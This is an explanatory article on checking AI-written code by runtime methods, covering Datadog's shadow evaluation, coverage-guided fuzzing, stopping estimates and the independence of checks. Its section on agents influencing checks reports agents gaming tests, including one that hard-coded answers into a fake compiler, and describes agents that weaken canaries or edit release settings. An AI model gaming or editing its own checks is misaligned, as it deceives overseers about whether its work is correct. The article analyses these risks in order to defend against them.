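Meta has automated part of the judgement. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that a language model writes to expose differences in behaviour caused by risky code changes. Automated assessors filter the results, which cuts the number that people must examine by 70%, and engineers then confirm whether each remaining difference was intended. Deciding whether an order for ten lamps should get $20 or $30 off is probably quicker than reading the code that calculates the discount. But the person deciding has to know what the shop wanted, and can judge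 only the differences that the requests produced.

A comparison also covers only the outputs the team records, so comparing responses alone would miss a new line of code that logs customers' addresses. ServiceLab goes beyond responses in at least one way, by counting how many times each version reads from Meta's main database. The shop could also compare log entries and calls to other services, but the results would be noisier.

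### Datadog's self-optimising service

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses shadow traffic to approve AI-written code without human review. Chen and Nalla describe the system in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, the company's account of its own product.

Unicron is a service that receives measurements from customers' computers and keeps running totals, maximums and averages, so that a dashboard can show average processor use without scanning millions of readings. The fastest way to calculate these depends on what each customer measures, which keeps changing, so a second system, BitsEvolve, rewrites Unicron's calculation for each customer in five stages.

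In the first stage, specialisation, BitsEvolve writes one customer's identity and list of queries directly into the code. The compiler can then remove the parts this customer doesn't need and calculate some values in advance.

A language model then searches for faster versions of the code. BitsEvolve keeps a database of every candidate, and for each new generation it picks a parent and takes ideas from other fast candidates. The model can also explore the rest of the codebase to find which libraries it may use. Long files caused problems. In one early run, all 30 attempts failed to compile until the engineers moved some test code elsewhere.

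The third stage is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has certain properties. The tool Verus proves that the libraries for decoding incoming messages don't overflow, loop forever or read invalid memory. The proofs don't cover the calculation that the model rewrites, so they don't show that a customer's totals are right.

That depends on the fourth stage, shadow evaluation. Unicron splits incoming messages into two sets. BitsEvolve uses one set while searching and never receives the other, so it can't produce code that merely repeats the expected answers. Unicron runs each candidate on the held-back messages and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the output. If it differs from the hash of the original code's output, Unicron rejects the candidate, however fast it is.

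Unicron replaces its own code while running. Batches already in progress finish on the old code, and later ones use the new version. The new code runs in a WebAssembly sandbox, so it can't read the rest of the program's memory or use the operating system without permission. Unicron also checks a digital signature to confirm where the code came from.

In Datadog's main example, a customer monitored processor use across 100 services. After three generations with Claude Opus 4.6, throughput rose 270%, from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second. Datadog had scaled Unicron down to measure it under load, so these figures don't show the capacity of the full service. Part of the gain came from specialising the original code, which was written to handle every customer. Specialisation alone made it 44.5% faster, and the model's changes added another 155%. The model replaced a check of each measurement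 against every query with a table that finds the right query in one step. On a second workload, the improvement was 541%.

Chen and Nalla say full autonomy was possible because the calculation is "constrained enough that every property we care about is machine-checkable." This is convincing for the task they chose. A faster calculation should give exactly the same totals, so nobody has to judge whether a difference was intended. The code makes no payments and sends no emails that a replay would have to imitate, and the sandbox limits what a bad version can do. Few changes that coding agents make to an ordinary product meet all these conditions.

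A matching hash shows only that the new code was right on the messages Unicron held back. Chen and Nalla don't say how many there were. If there were a million, and messages were independent, the rule of three would still allow up to three wrong results per million, or about one every 13 seconds at the new speed. They also say that customers' measurements change constantly, so new kinds of messages that were in neither set could appear after the switch. Datadog could reduce this risk by continuing to run the original code on a sample of live messages after each switch and comparing the totals.

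## Fuzzing

Canary releases and traffic replay test a program only on requests that customers send, whereas a fuzzer generates its own, often thousands a second. The fuzzer normally runs on a separate copy of the program before release, so the failures it finds don't reach users. But most random input is useless. A checkout that expects an order, for example, immediately rejects a string of random characters, so most of its code never runs.

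### The coverage-guided loop

Many fuzzers deal with this by recording which parts of the program each input runs, known as its coverage. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* explains how AFL, one of the most popular, does it. AFL adds small pieces of code to the program that record which branches an input takes. The team supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds, and often a harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the code under test. The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

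1. Pick one of the saved inputs.
2. Change it slightly, or join its first half to the second half of another.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If an oracle detects a failure, report the input.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, save it.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes when a customer enters the voucher code SALE:

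```
if code[0] == "S":
    if code[1] == "A":
        if code[2] == "L":
            if code[3] == "E":
                crash()
```

Each character can take 256 values, so a random guess at all four has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from the code XQZT and change one character at a time. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the first character and a 1 in 256 chance of changing it to S, so it needs about 1,024 attempts. The result, SQZT, reaches the second condition, so the fuzzer saves it.

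The fuzzer now has two saved inputs and picks the useful one half the time, so finding the A takes about 2,048 attempts. The L takes 3,072 and the E takes 4,096, bringing the total to about 10,000. In a talk that uses an equivalent example, the fuzzing researcher Böhme (2023) adds that favouring the saved input that exercises the rarest behaviour cuts this to about 4,000. The advantage over blind guessing grows quickly with length. An eight-character code would take about 18 billion billion attempts by blind guessing and about 74,000 with coverage feedback.

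This works only if partial progress changes the coverage. If the program compares the whole code with SALE in one step, SQZT runs the same instructions as XQZT, and the fuzzer can only guess. Some fuzzers also track the values being compared, which helps in this case.

Code coverage doesn't measure progress that only changes a program's data. In a video game, for example, walking right runs the same code at every step, so coverage doesn't increase as the fuzzer gets closer to the end of a level. An earlier tool, IJON, let programmers add annotations marking which values count as progress. *AIJon* (2026) has a language model write the annotations. They worked about as well as the human ones on Super Mario Bros., but on a set of programs with known vulnerabilities, the fuzzer found 16 of the vulnerabilities faster and 18 more slowly.

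### Oracles that detect more than crashes

Nobody can examine a billion outputs, so step 4 needs an automatic oracle. Crashes are the easiest failures to detect, and memory-error detectors turn more faults into crashes. In C or C++, a program that writes past the end of a list may overwrite an unrelated value and keep running. AddressSanitizer, a widely used detector, places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if it accesses one.

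*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, contains 77 verified vulnerabilities from 43 open-source projects. AddressSanitizer confirms 53 of them, and other general-purpose detectors confirm the rest. A team can use these detectors on code that nobody has read, but they help much less with languages such as Python and JavaScript, which prevent most memory errors by design.

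*Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes crash oracles as "sound but not complete", meaning that the failures they report are real but they miss others. It recommends measuring what they miss by planting many small faults, called mutants, and counting how many go undetected. Changing × to + in the shop's discount function would create a mutant that a fuzzer checking only for crashes would miss. The method assumes that tests that catch small planted faults will also catch larger real ones.

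Programmers can strengthen the oracle by writing invariants into the code as assertions, which stop the program when a condition is false. The shop could assert that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The same assertion would work during a canary release, but a fuzzer can test it on sequences of actions that customers rarely produce, such as partly refunding an order, editing it and then cancelling it.

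A round-trip property requires that doing something and then undoing it restores the original. If the shop exports an order to a file and imports it again, the order should be unchanged. Testing this catches an export that drops the apostrophe from "O'Brien", and nobody has to supply a correct file for comparison. It can't catch a mistake that the export and import share. If both swap the day and the month, the order comes back intact, but the accountant's software will misread the date in the file.

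### Csmith and the comparison of compilers

Another oracle compares the outputs of two or more programs that should give the same answer. Traffic replay does this with an old and a new version of the same program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compares independently written compilers this way, using test programs from a generator called Csmith.

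Csmith generates a random C program. The tester compiles it with several compilers, runs each result, and compares checksums of the program's final data. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester can assume that the majority is right, though this is only a rule of thumb.

The hard part is making sure that different results from two compilers indicate a bug in at least one of them. The C standard leaves the result of 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and allows compilers a choice of behaviours in 52 other situations. A program that depends on any of these can give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program as it generates it and by adding safety checks. It began as a 1,600-line tool and grew to 40,000 lines, and most of its complexity comes from the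 need to avoid these behaviours.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the GCC compiler produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, also mistranslated some programs because of bugs in parts that the proof didn't cover.

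Any single test generator eventually stops finding new bugs. In 2019, a million Csmith tests ran overnight without exposing a fault in the LLVM compiler. YARPGen, a newer generator that writes different kinds of programs, found many bugs in mainstream compilers that Csmith could not. A long run without failures may therefore mean only that the remaining faults need inputs the fuzzer doesn't produce.

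Compilers suit this method unusually well because several teams have implemented the same detailed standard. The shop has only one version of its checkout code. It could have a second agent write another version from the same description and compare the two, but both agents might misread the description in the same way, especially if they use the same model.

### Fuzzing a running service

A fuzzer can also send requests to a service over a network, as the shop's website does. Random requests mostly fail, because many requests depend on earlier ones. For example, a request to pay for an order fails unless an earlier request created that order.

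Microsoft's RESTler reads a machine-readable description of a service's interface and works out, for example, that "create order" returns an order number and "pay" requires one. It then builds longer and longer sequences, such as creating an order, paying for it and requesting a refund, and tries different values in each request. The service's responses show which sequences are valid and worth extending.

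RESTler's basic test for a bug is whether a web service returns an internal error code. It can also check general rules, such as that deleted items stay inaccessible and that one user cannot open another user's items. Checking these rules can expose security faults that cause no crash.

The safest target for fuzzing is a running copy of the service with fake customers, its own database, and simulated payment and email providers. Replayed traffic needs similar protection, but fuzzing is riskier because it deliberately produces malformed requests. In the incident at Meta, one bad request was enough to disable a machine.

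A copy can differ from the real service in its settings or scale, so a team may also want to fuzz the real service. The team could limit the fuzzer to test accounts whose orders the warehouse ignores, to requests that have already run safely on the copy, and to a few requests a second. It should also stop the test automatically if errors rise. A rate limit prevents overload, but it can't stop one request from corrupting data shared between customers, so the team should do most of its fuzzing on the copy.

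### Deterministic simulation

Some failures depend on timing. For example, two customers might order the last lamp at almost the same moment. If the servers handling the orders both check the stock before either records a sale, both will sell the lamp. An ordinary fuzzer could send this pair of orders many times without triggering the failure, and engineers might struggle to reproduce it when it does occur.

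Deterministic simulation, a method popularised by the developers of the database FoundationDB, varies the timing as well as the requests. It works like this:

1. Engineers run all the servers inside one program, with a simulated clock, network and disk.
2. A random-number generator decides which server acts next and how long each message takes.
3. The generator also injects breakdowns, such as a lost message, a failed disk write or a server crash.
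4. The simulation checks invariants throughout, such as "the shop never sells more lamps than it has".
5. If an invariant fails, engineers rerun the simulation with the same starting number, and exactly the same events happen again.

The last step makes rare timing faults practical to fix, because the team can repeat the failure as often as needed and then confirm that the repair works. The simulated clock can also skip idle periods, so testing a 30-second timeout takes far less than 30 seconds.

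The method is easiest to adopt when a program is new, because every part has to get its time, random numbers and messages from the simulator. One library that reads the real clock can make a failure impossible to repeat. The simulator also covers only the breakdowns its developers included. Some real disks report that they have saved data when they haven't. If the simulated disk never does this, the program can pass every run and still lose orders in production.

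### When to stop

A fuzzer can run indefinitely, so the team has to decide when to stop a run that has found no failures. After a billion random inputs without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a billion. But the rule doesn't measure whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program, which would be a good reason to continue.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how much a survey has missed. An ecologist who keeps finding species represented by a single insect has probably missed many others. In fuzzing, the "species" are behaviours, such as the different paths that inputs take through the code. If f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs, then:

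chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ ÷ n

This is because, if the fuzzer had run a given input last, that input's behaviour would have been new only if no other input showed the same behaviour, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

If a fuzzer has run a billion inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is 20 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 2 in 100 million. The team can expect to run about 50 million more inputs before the next discovery, which would take 83 minutes at 10,000 inputs a second. A failure that the oracle can detect and that hasn't happened yet would also count as a new behaviour, so the chance of finding one on the next input should be no higher than 2 in 100 million.

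Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library used in many browsers:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance of a new path on the next input | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

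Discoveries were becoming much rarer, but a team that looked only at the time since the last one would have concluded the opposite. After 12 hours of fuzzing, the last discovery was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours, it was 31 seconds old. The fuzzer ran for a week in all and found no crash.

All these estimates apply only to inputs that this fuzzer generates. Customers and attackers will send different ones, so 2 in 100 million is not the chance that the next real order will expose a fault.

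### Why coverage feedback distorts the estimate

The formula assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the run. Coverage feedback breaks this assumption, so early attempts can be poor evidence about later ones. In the voucher example, when the only saved input is XQZT, no single-character edit can produce SALE, so the chance of a crash is zero. After the fuzzer has also saved SQZT, SAZT and SALT, the chance is 1 in 4,096 on each attempt.

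*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that estimators designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided runs. An engineer who relies on them may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposes corrected estimators meant to let engineers stop fuzzing with confidence.

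Later results are less encouraging. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested one of the corrected estimators on eight programs, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every one. Another estimator's results were generally much too high. Their own version reduced the overestimate, but its results were still between about two and 700 times too high, depending on the program. Overestimates are safer because they waste computing time but don't give false confidence. Still, a team can't rely on either kind of estimate.

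Lee and Böhme also found that in blind fuzzing, one input can run hundreds of pieces of code for the first time, which inflates f₁ if each piece is counted separately. In their example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program and raises f₁ from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of more than 10. They instead count the inputs that run at least one of the pieces of code counted in f₁, which gives 3 in 100. For blind fuzzing, this cut the median error to about a fifth.

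Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a simpler idea, held by some researchers, that the distortion becomes negligible when the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The paper describes the planned experiment and has no results yet.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

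*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on nearly 300 open-source programs. It found that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because the easy bugs are found early and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. If each extra bug requires doubling the number of machines, five extra bugs require 32 times as many.

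Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times recorded in ordinary runs, assuming that coordinating the machines adds no overhead. In practice, fuzzing would take more computing power than they calculated. Attackers who use the same fuzzer and setup also need increasing amounts of computing power to find more bugs, which is somewhat reassuring for the team. But an attacker with a different generator or a better oracle may find other bugs with little computing power.

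Fuzzing has an advantage over canary releases for a team whose agents produce many changes a day, because separate machines can fuzz 40 changes at once without the tests interfering with one another. The team can also reuse inputs saved from earlier runs on each change, which quickly tests the behaviour those inputs reach. A short run is much less useful for code that the agent has just added, because the saved inputs may not reach it.

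### AI-written harnesses

Many programs can't be fuzzed until someone writes a harness, and language models now do this cheaply. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports model fees of about $300 for its full run and about $500 for generating additional seeds for the projects that collaborated with the researchers. Bugs found in those projects earned a $120,000 bounty after an independent review by the sponsor. OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt internet traffic, adopted a rewritten harness that covers 2.64 times as many branches.

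The researchers' system ranks parts of a program by how dangerous they look and writes harnesses for the highest-ranked ones. On five projects where these harnesses had found bugs, the researchers added 25 harnesses for lower-ranked parts and ran them under the same ten-hour limit. The added harnesses found no new memory-safety crashes. The researchers take this to mean that the first harnesses had found practically everything findable, but the result supports that only for this fuzzer, these detectors and ten-hour runs.

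A poor harness can also raise false alarms. If the shop's website already rejects orders for a negative number of items, a harness that passes such an order directly to the discount function may cause a crash that no customer could trigger. *SAFuzz* (2026) attributes many false crashes from an earlier harness generator to this kind of mistake. Its own system for fuzzing code written by language models adapts its tests to each program's purpose and checks for excessive running time and numerical overflow as well as crashes.

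Models can also write the test inputs. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a compiler fuzzer that used a language model to write unusual but valid programs. Comparing the compilers' output on these programs revealed bugs in GCC and LLVM that their developers confirmed.

### Fuzzing against reading

Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith and YARPGen, used both to test a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. In earlier tests, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the compiler bug it exposed. After 11 fixes, the compiler processed about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight without mistranslating any.

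Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, which also produced no mistranslations. This result is stronger because Codex had been fixing failures found by YARPGen and could not have fitted its repairs to Csmith's programs. By the rule of three, the compiler's failure rate on programs like Csmith's is below about 1.5 in 100,000, compared with 14 in 101 at the start.

Regehr didn't try to understand the compiler or judge the fixes beyond whether they appeared to work, so this comes close to what advocates of runtime checks propose. It still needed an expert, because one of the reduced programs contained undefined behaviour and Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler for it. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. Regehr also expects more faults in features that the generators don't cover. In 2011, for instance, Csmith's programs contained no text strings, floating-point numbers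 or recursion.

*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) compares fuzzing with having AI agents read the code. Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, had an agent write a fuzzer for an NVIDIA compiler and did not read the fuzzer's code. In three days, the fuzzer found 40 programs that the compiler mistranslated, though some probably had the same cause. Not reading the fuzzer's code was a reasonable risk while it was finding bugs, because Lebar could confirm each one by running the program. It would be a bigger risk if the fuzzer found nothing, since that could mean either that the compiler was correct or that the fuzzer was broken.

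Lebar used the same approach on the part of LLVM that produces code for AMD's graphics chips. When new bugs began to take hours to find, Lebar had groups of 50 agents read the source code instead. They reported a bug every four minutes but cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, compared with about $1,000 for a few days of fuzzing. The bugs they reported were less severe on average, and the reports were sometimes wrong, whereas each of the fuzzer's reports came with a program that demonstrably failed.

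The agents found one especially serious bug: LLVM could split a single write to memory into two, so another part of the program might read a half-written value. Lebar thinks fuzzing would have been very unlikely to find this bug, because the failure depends on rare timing, and would skip fuzzing next time if there were enough money for agents. The experience supports reading code as well as running it, but since agents did the reading, it doesn't support line-by-line review by humans.

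### Failures that no stated property forbids

Fuzzing is weakest when a program gives wrong results without crashing. The shop's faulty discount function has only three lines, and a few orders are enough to run them all. After a billion orders, the fuzzer would have found no crashes and no path seen exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new path would be zero, but most members' discounts would still be wrong. To catch the fault, someone has to state a property based on the actual offer, such as "doubling a small order doubles its discount".

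A missing permission check can look just as normal. Suppose a customer viewing order 5001 changes the number in the web address to 5002 and sees a stranger's order. The service returns a well-formed page and no error. RESTler's rule about items that belong to other users could catch this if the team gives it two test accounts. But no general rule can determine whether warehouse staff may issue refunds, because that is the shop's decision.

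Fuzzing also needs a stated property to detect leaks of private data. The team could give each test customer an address that appears nowhere else, then search the logs for it after every fuzzing run. This would catch the agent's extra line that logs addresses, but the team would also have to search the program's outgoing requests to catch a line that sends them to an outside advertising company.

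## When the agent can influence the check

A team that has stopped reading code still has to write the properties, log searches and alarm rules for its runtime checks, and it may be tempted to give that work to the coding agent too. Agents already write tests and fuzzing harnesses, and they often have permission to edit the files that control a release. The agent then influences both the code and the checks on it.

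### What independence means

A check is independent of the code if whatever causes a fault in the code doesn't also make the check miss that fault. Suppose an agent misreads one request in 20. If it writes both the code and the check from a single reading, both will be wrong on one request in 20. If somebody else writes the check and also misreads one request in 20, but their misreadings are unrelated to the agent's, both will be wrong on only one request in 400.

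A check can lose its independence in three ways:

1. The agent writes both the code and the check, and repeats the same misunderstanding in each.
2. The agent knows what the check measures and revises the code until it passes, perhaps for the wrong reason.
3. The agent can edit the tests, release settings or alarms that judge its code.

An agent could also conceal a fault deliberately, and the same weaknesses would make that easier.

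Live traffic gives some protection because customers, rather than the agent, choose the inputs. But someone still decides which measurements a canary compares, which differences a replay ignores and which properties a fuzzer tests. If the agent makes those decisions, the check can miss faults even though the traffic is real.

### The same misunderstanding twice

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, studied how faulty code affects the tests that a language model writes for it. They asked 11 models to write tests for 470 short programming problems and varied what each model saw. Averaged over the three sets of problems, the results were:

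| What the model saw | Tests that correct code passes | Faults the tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Giving a model faulty code along with a good description cut the share of correct tests it wrote by about a third. The tests caught the fewest faults when the model had only the faulty code, which is roughly what happens when someone tells an agent to "add tests for this function". A team can avoid much of this problem by giving the test writer the description but not the code.

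On real projects, the models caught 13.5% of faults when shown the corrected code and 7.1% when shown the faulty code. That comparison covers only 41 of the 993 tasks the researchers tried, because the models wrote no correct tests for the others. A model's own faulty code reduced the accuracy of its tests about half as much as faulty code from elsewhere, which is more encouraging for agents that test their own work.

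The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are much weaker than current ones. But the models that were better at programming were not clearly harder to mislead. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also cites a later study in which faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested whether a separate agent writes better tests than the agent that wrote the code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as one for booking rooms, and tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model, without the first copy's conversation, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services. The first copy's tests caught 85.1% of them on average, and the fresh copy's caught 95.4%.

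The first copy wrote correct services in all 15 runs, so the experiment never produced a misunderstanding for the two copies to share. The first copy's tests missed faults because it had handled some details correctly without testing them. For example, a service should recognise a repeated payment even if the customer has logged in again, but the tests never checked this, so they would still pass if a later change broke it.

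Using a different company's model to write the tests didn't help. Tests from GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults, the same as the first copy's own tests, though a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence about mixing models in general. A vague request may also mislead every model that reads it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers programs from 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and traces most of their errors to weaknesses in the specification.

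### Fitting the code to the check

An agent that understands a request perfectly can still write code that suits the tests better than it suits the user. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and rerun tests that covered each feature separately, but the researchers withheld a second set that used the same features together, as real users would.

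Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-back ones. One agent wrote a SQL database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-back tests. The database could join two tables or group rows, but it failed when a query did both, because the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that shared no information with the others.

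In the most extreme case, an agent writing a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

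Such deliberate shortcuts were rare, and features that failed in combination were much more common. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models and tended to be bigger for larger programs. When the researchers showed the agents additional tests that combined features, the database's gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points.

Agents can also tailor code to what a canary measures. Suppose the shop's canary monitors the error rate, and a new checkout sometimes fails because the payment service times out. The agent could fix the timeout, or it could catch the error and show the customer an ordinary page without taking the order. Either change would lower the error rate, but counting completed orders would expose the second.

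Repeated attempts also weaken a canary. Suppose it has an 80% chance of catching a particular fault, and after each failure the agent submits a slightly different version that still contains the fault. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team can reduce this risk by requiring an explanation of each failure before the next attempt, or by running the next canary for longer.

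### Editing the check

An agent that can edit the release settings can pass the checks without changing the code. It might raise the error rate allowed in a canary release, add the discount to the fields excluded from the replay comparison, or let a release continue after a failed test. It could do any of these while trying to unblock an ordinary task.

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (October 2026), Soualhi and Suleiman examined how often people review changes that edit both an application and its deployment infrastructure, meaning the files that control how a project tests, packages and runs its code. They studied 26,999 merged changes from June and July 2025, all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The changes come from two collections, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, the second of which also includes changes by people. About 4.5% of the agents' changes edited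 both application and infrastructure, and most of these edited the instructions for automated building and testing.

To isolate the effect of the infrastructure edits, the researchers paired each of these changes with one by the same agent that edited only application code. The two changes in a pair also had to:

- affect a similar part of the project;
- belong to a project in the same family of programming languages;
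- either both include tests or both leave them out;
- edit a similar number of application files.

If the paired changes are otherwise alike, a difference in how often people reviewed them comes from the infrastructure edits. The researchers could not match changes by purpose, so a bug fix may have been paired with a new feature. They found 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M, and matched 79 pairs of changes by people in the same way. The table gives the share that projects merged with no review or comment from anyone but the author:

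| Author and collection | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Changes that edited infrastructure were slightly more likely to be reviewed in one collection. In the other, they appeared less likely to be reviewed, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Agents' edits to the release machinery therefore did not reliably receive extra attention. Half of the unreviewed changes merged within about 31 minutes.

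Some of the unreviewed changes may come from project owners merging their own agents' work. To rule this out, the researchers looked separately at 2,232 changes of all kinds by outside contributors, who could not edit the project directly. Someone else reviewed 82.7% of the people's changes and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for an agent's change. Odds are the chance of a review divided by the chance of none, so this figure sounds larger than the 19-point difference between the two rates.

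Here, "unreviewed" means that GitHub has no record of a review, since a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. The data are also old, and Agarwal and colleagues found that projects were reviewing most agents' changes by early 2026. Soualhi and Suleiman say their results may not apply to companies with automated canary checks. They also did not test whether any of the changes weakened a check.

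If a change rewrites the instructions for testing it, a passing result is no longer independent evidence that the change works. Security specialists call the malicious version of this "poisoned pipeline execution".

### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM, where people neither write nor review the code, designed its checks to stop agents from editing them or writing code just to pass them. McCarthy says the team replaced ordinary tests with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often stores these outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see or rewrite them. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring outside testers.

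The team runs the software through its scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. The team then estimates the share of runs that would satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction". This allows for software whose output varies between runs, but it also makes the model's judgement part of the oracle.

The product manages access to other companies' services, so the team built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Agents wrote the imitations from the services' public documentation. According to Willison, their creator aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public software libraries for connecting to each service. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

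Stanford Law School objects that similar models build and judge the software, so both may miss the same thing. A person who writes a test brings different assumptions from the programmer's, and that difference shrinks when one model does both jobs. The objection applies equally to AI reviewers that replace human ones. It also applies to the imitations, because an agent that misreads Slack's documentation could make the same mistake in both the product and the imitation of Slack. Testing against the public libraries helps because other people wrote them, but it can't check behaviour that the libraries never use.

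StrongDM's scenarios are probably better evidence than tests that the coding agent writes for itself. In Sion and April's work, a fresh copy of the same model caught more faults than the first copy. But McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so we can't tell how many faults the scenarios miss.

Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) describes a different team, two people who rely on several layers of automated checks and spend more on running them than on AI. They merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. They made seven urgent fixes for defects in August, two in October and one in November. That is a low number for so many changes, but it leaves out defects that nobody noticed and any that the team fixed in an ordinary release, which is usually soon enough when a team merges 30 changes a day.

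### When the checks themselves fail

Automated checks can mislead the person who depends on them, as Ferris and Bonilla found when they studied a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking for a healthcare practice. They interviewed the platform's operator in June and August 2026 and compared the answers with six months of project records.

The operator, who had no software training, approved a plan for each feature before an agent wrote the code. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change. The operator then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform before approving its release. This worked well for pages she could see and use, but for hidden functions such as backups she had to trust the checks. Those checks included the backup monitors that did not test whether a backup was usable, the audit that stopped unnoticed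 and the report that left missing results out of its pass rate. The audit gave no warning when it stopped because it could report a failure only while it was running. If 100 checks should run, 90 return a result and 88 pass, the report gives a pass rate of 98% instead of 88%.

In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

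From these failures, Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions to ask about any check:

1. Does it observe the intended outcome, or something that is merely easier to measure?
2. Is there evidence that it ran?
3. Do missing or empty results stay visible?
4. Is its authority limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately cause harm?

The questions also apply to canaries. A canary that compares only error rates fails the first question if the new code gives customers the wrong discount. It fails the third if the new version crashes before sending any measurements and the analysis treats the missing data as "no errors".

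Even researchers who specialise in checking agents' work can make these mistakes. Sion and April's software could not run a common type of test and recorded every such test as a failure. It counted 282 valid tests as invalid, so it would have blocked correct programs in most runs. The researchers noticed only after the coding agent reported that its code was not causing the failures.

The healthcare study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group. The operator designed the checks, so her account may be too favourable, although the researchers tested it against the records where they could. They do not claim that her methods reduced defects or made the platform secure. Her checks addressed 69 of 84 items from published security guidance and US health-privacy rules, but this means only that a relevant check existed for each of the 69. The backup monitors show that a check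 can exist and still guarantee little. The agents that wrote the code and those that reviewed it came from the same family of models, so they may have missed the same faults.

### Restoring independence

**Held-back inputs** make it harder for an agent to fit its code to a check. When Sion and April's testing agent found a failure, it told the coding agent which input had failed, what the program did and which requirement this broke, but did not reveal the test itself. Each report still reveals one input, so a team should keep some inputs for a final test and never report their results to the agent. Datadog's held-back messages served a similar purpose. Traffic replay is a simple source of such inputs, because an agent that finishes its code on Monday cannot have seen Tuesday's orders.

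**Separate permissions** stop the agent from changing the check. The shop's agent should not be able to edit the canary's limits, the list of fields that replay ignores, the fuzzer's properties or the alarms. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that a person other than the author approve every change to sensitive infrastructure files, and that projects turn off automatic merging for those changes.

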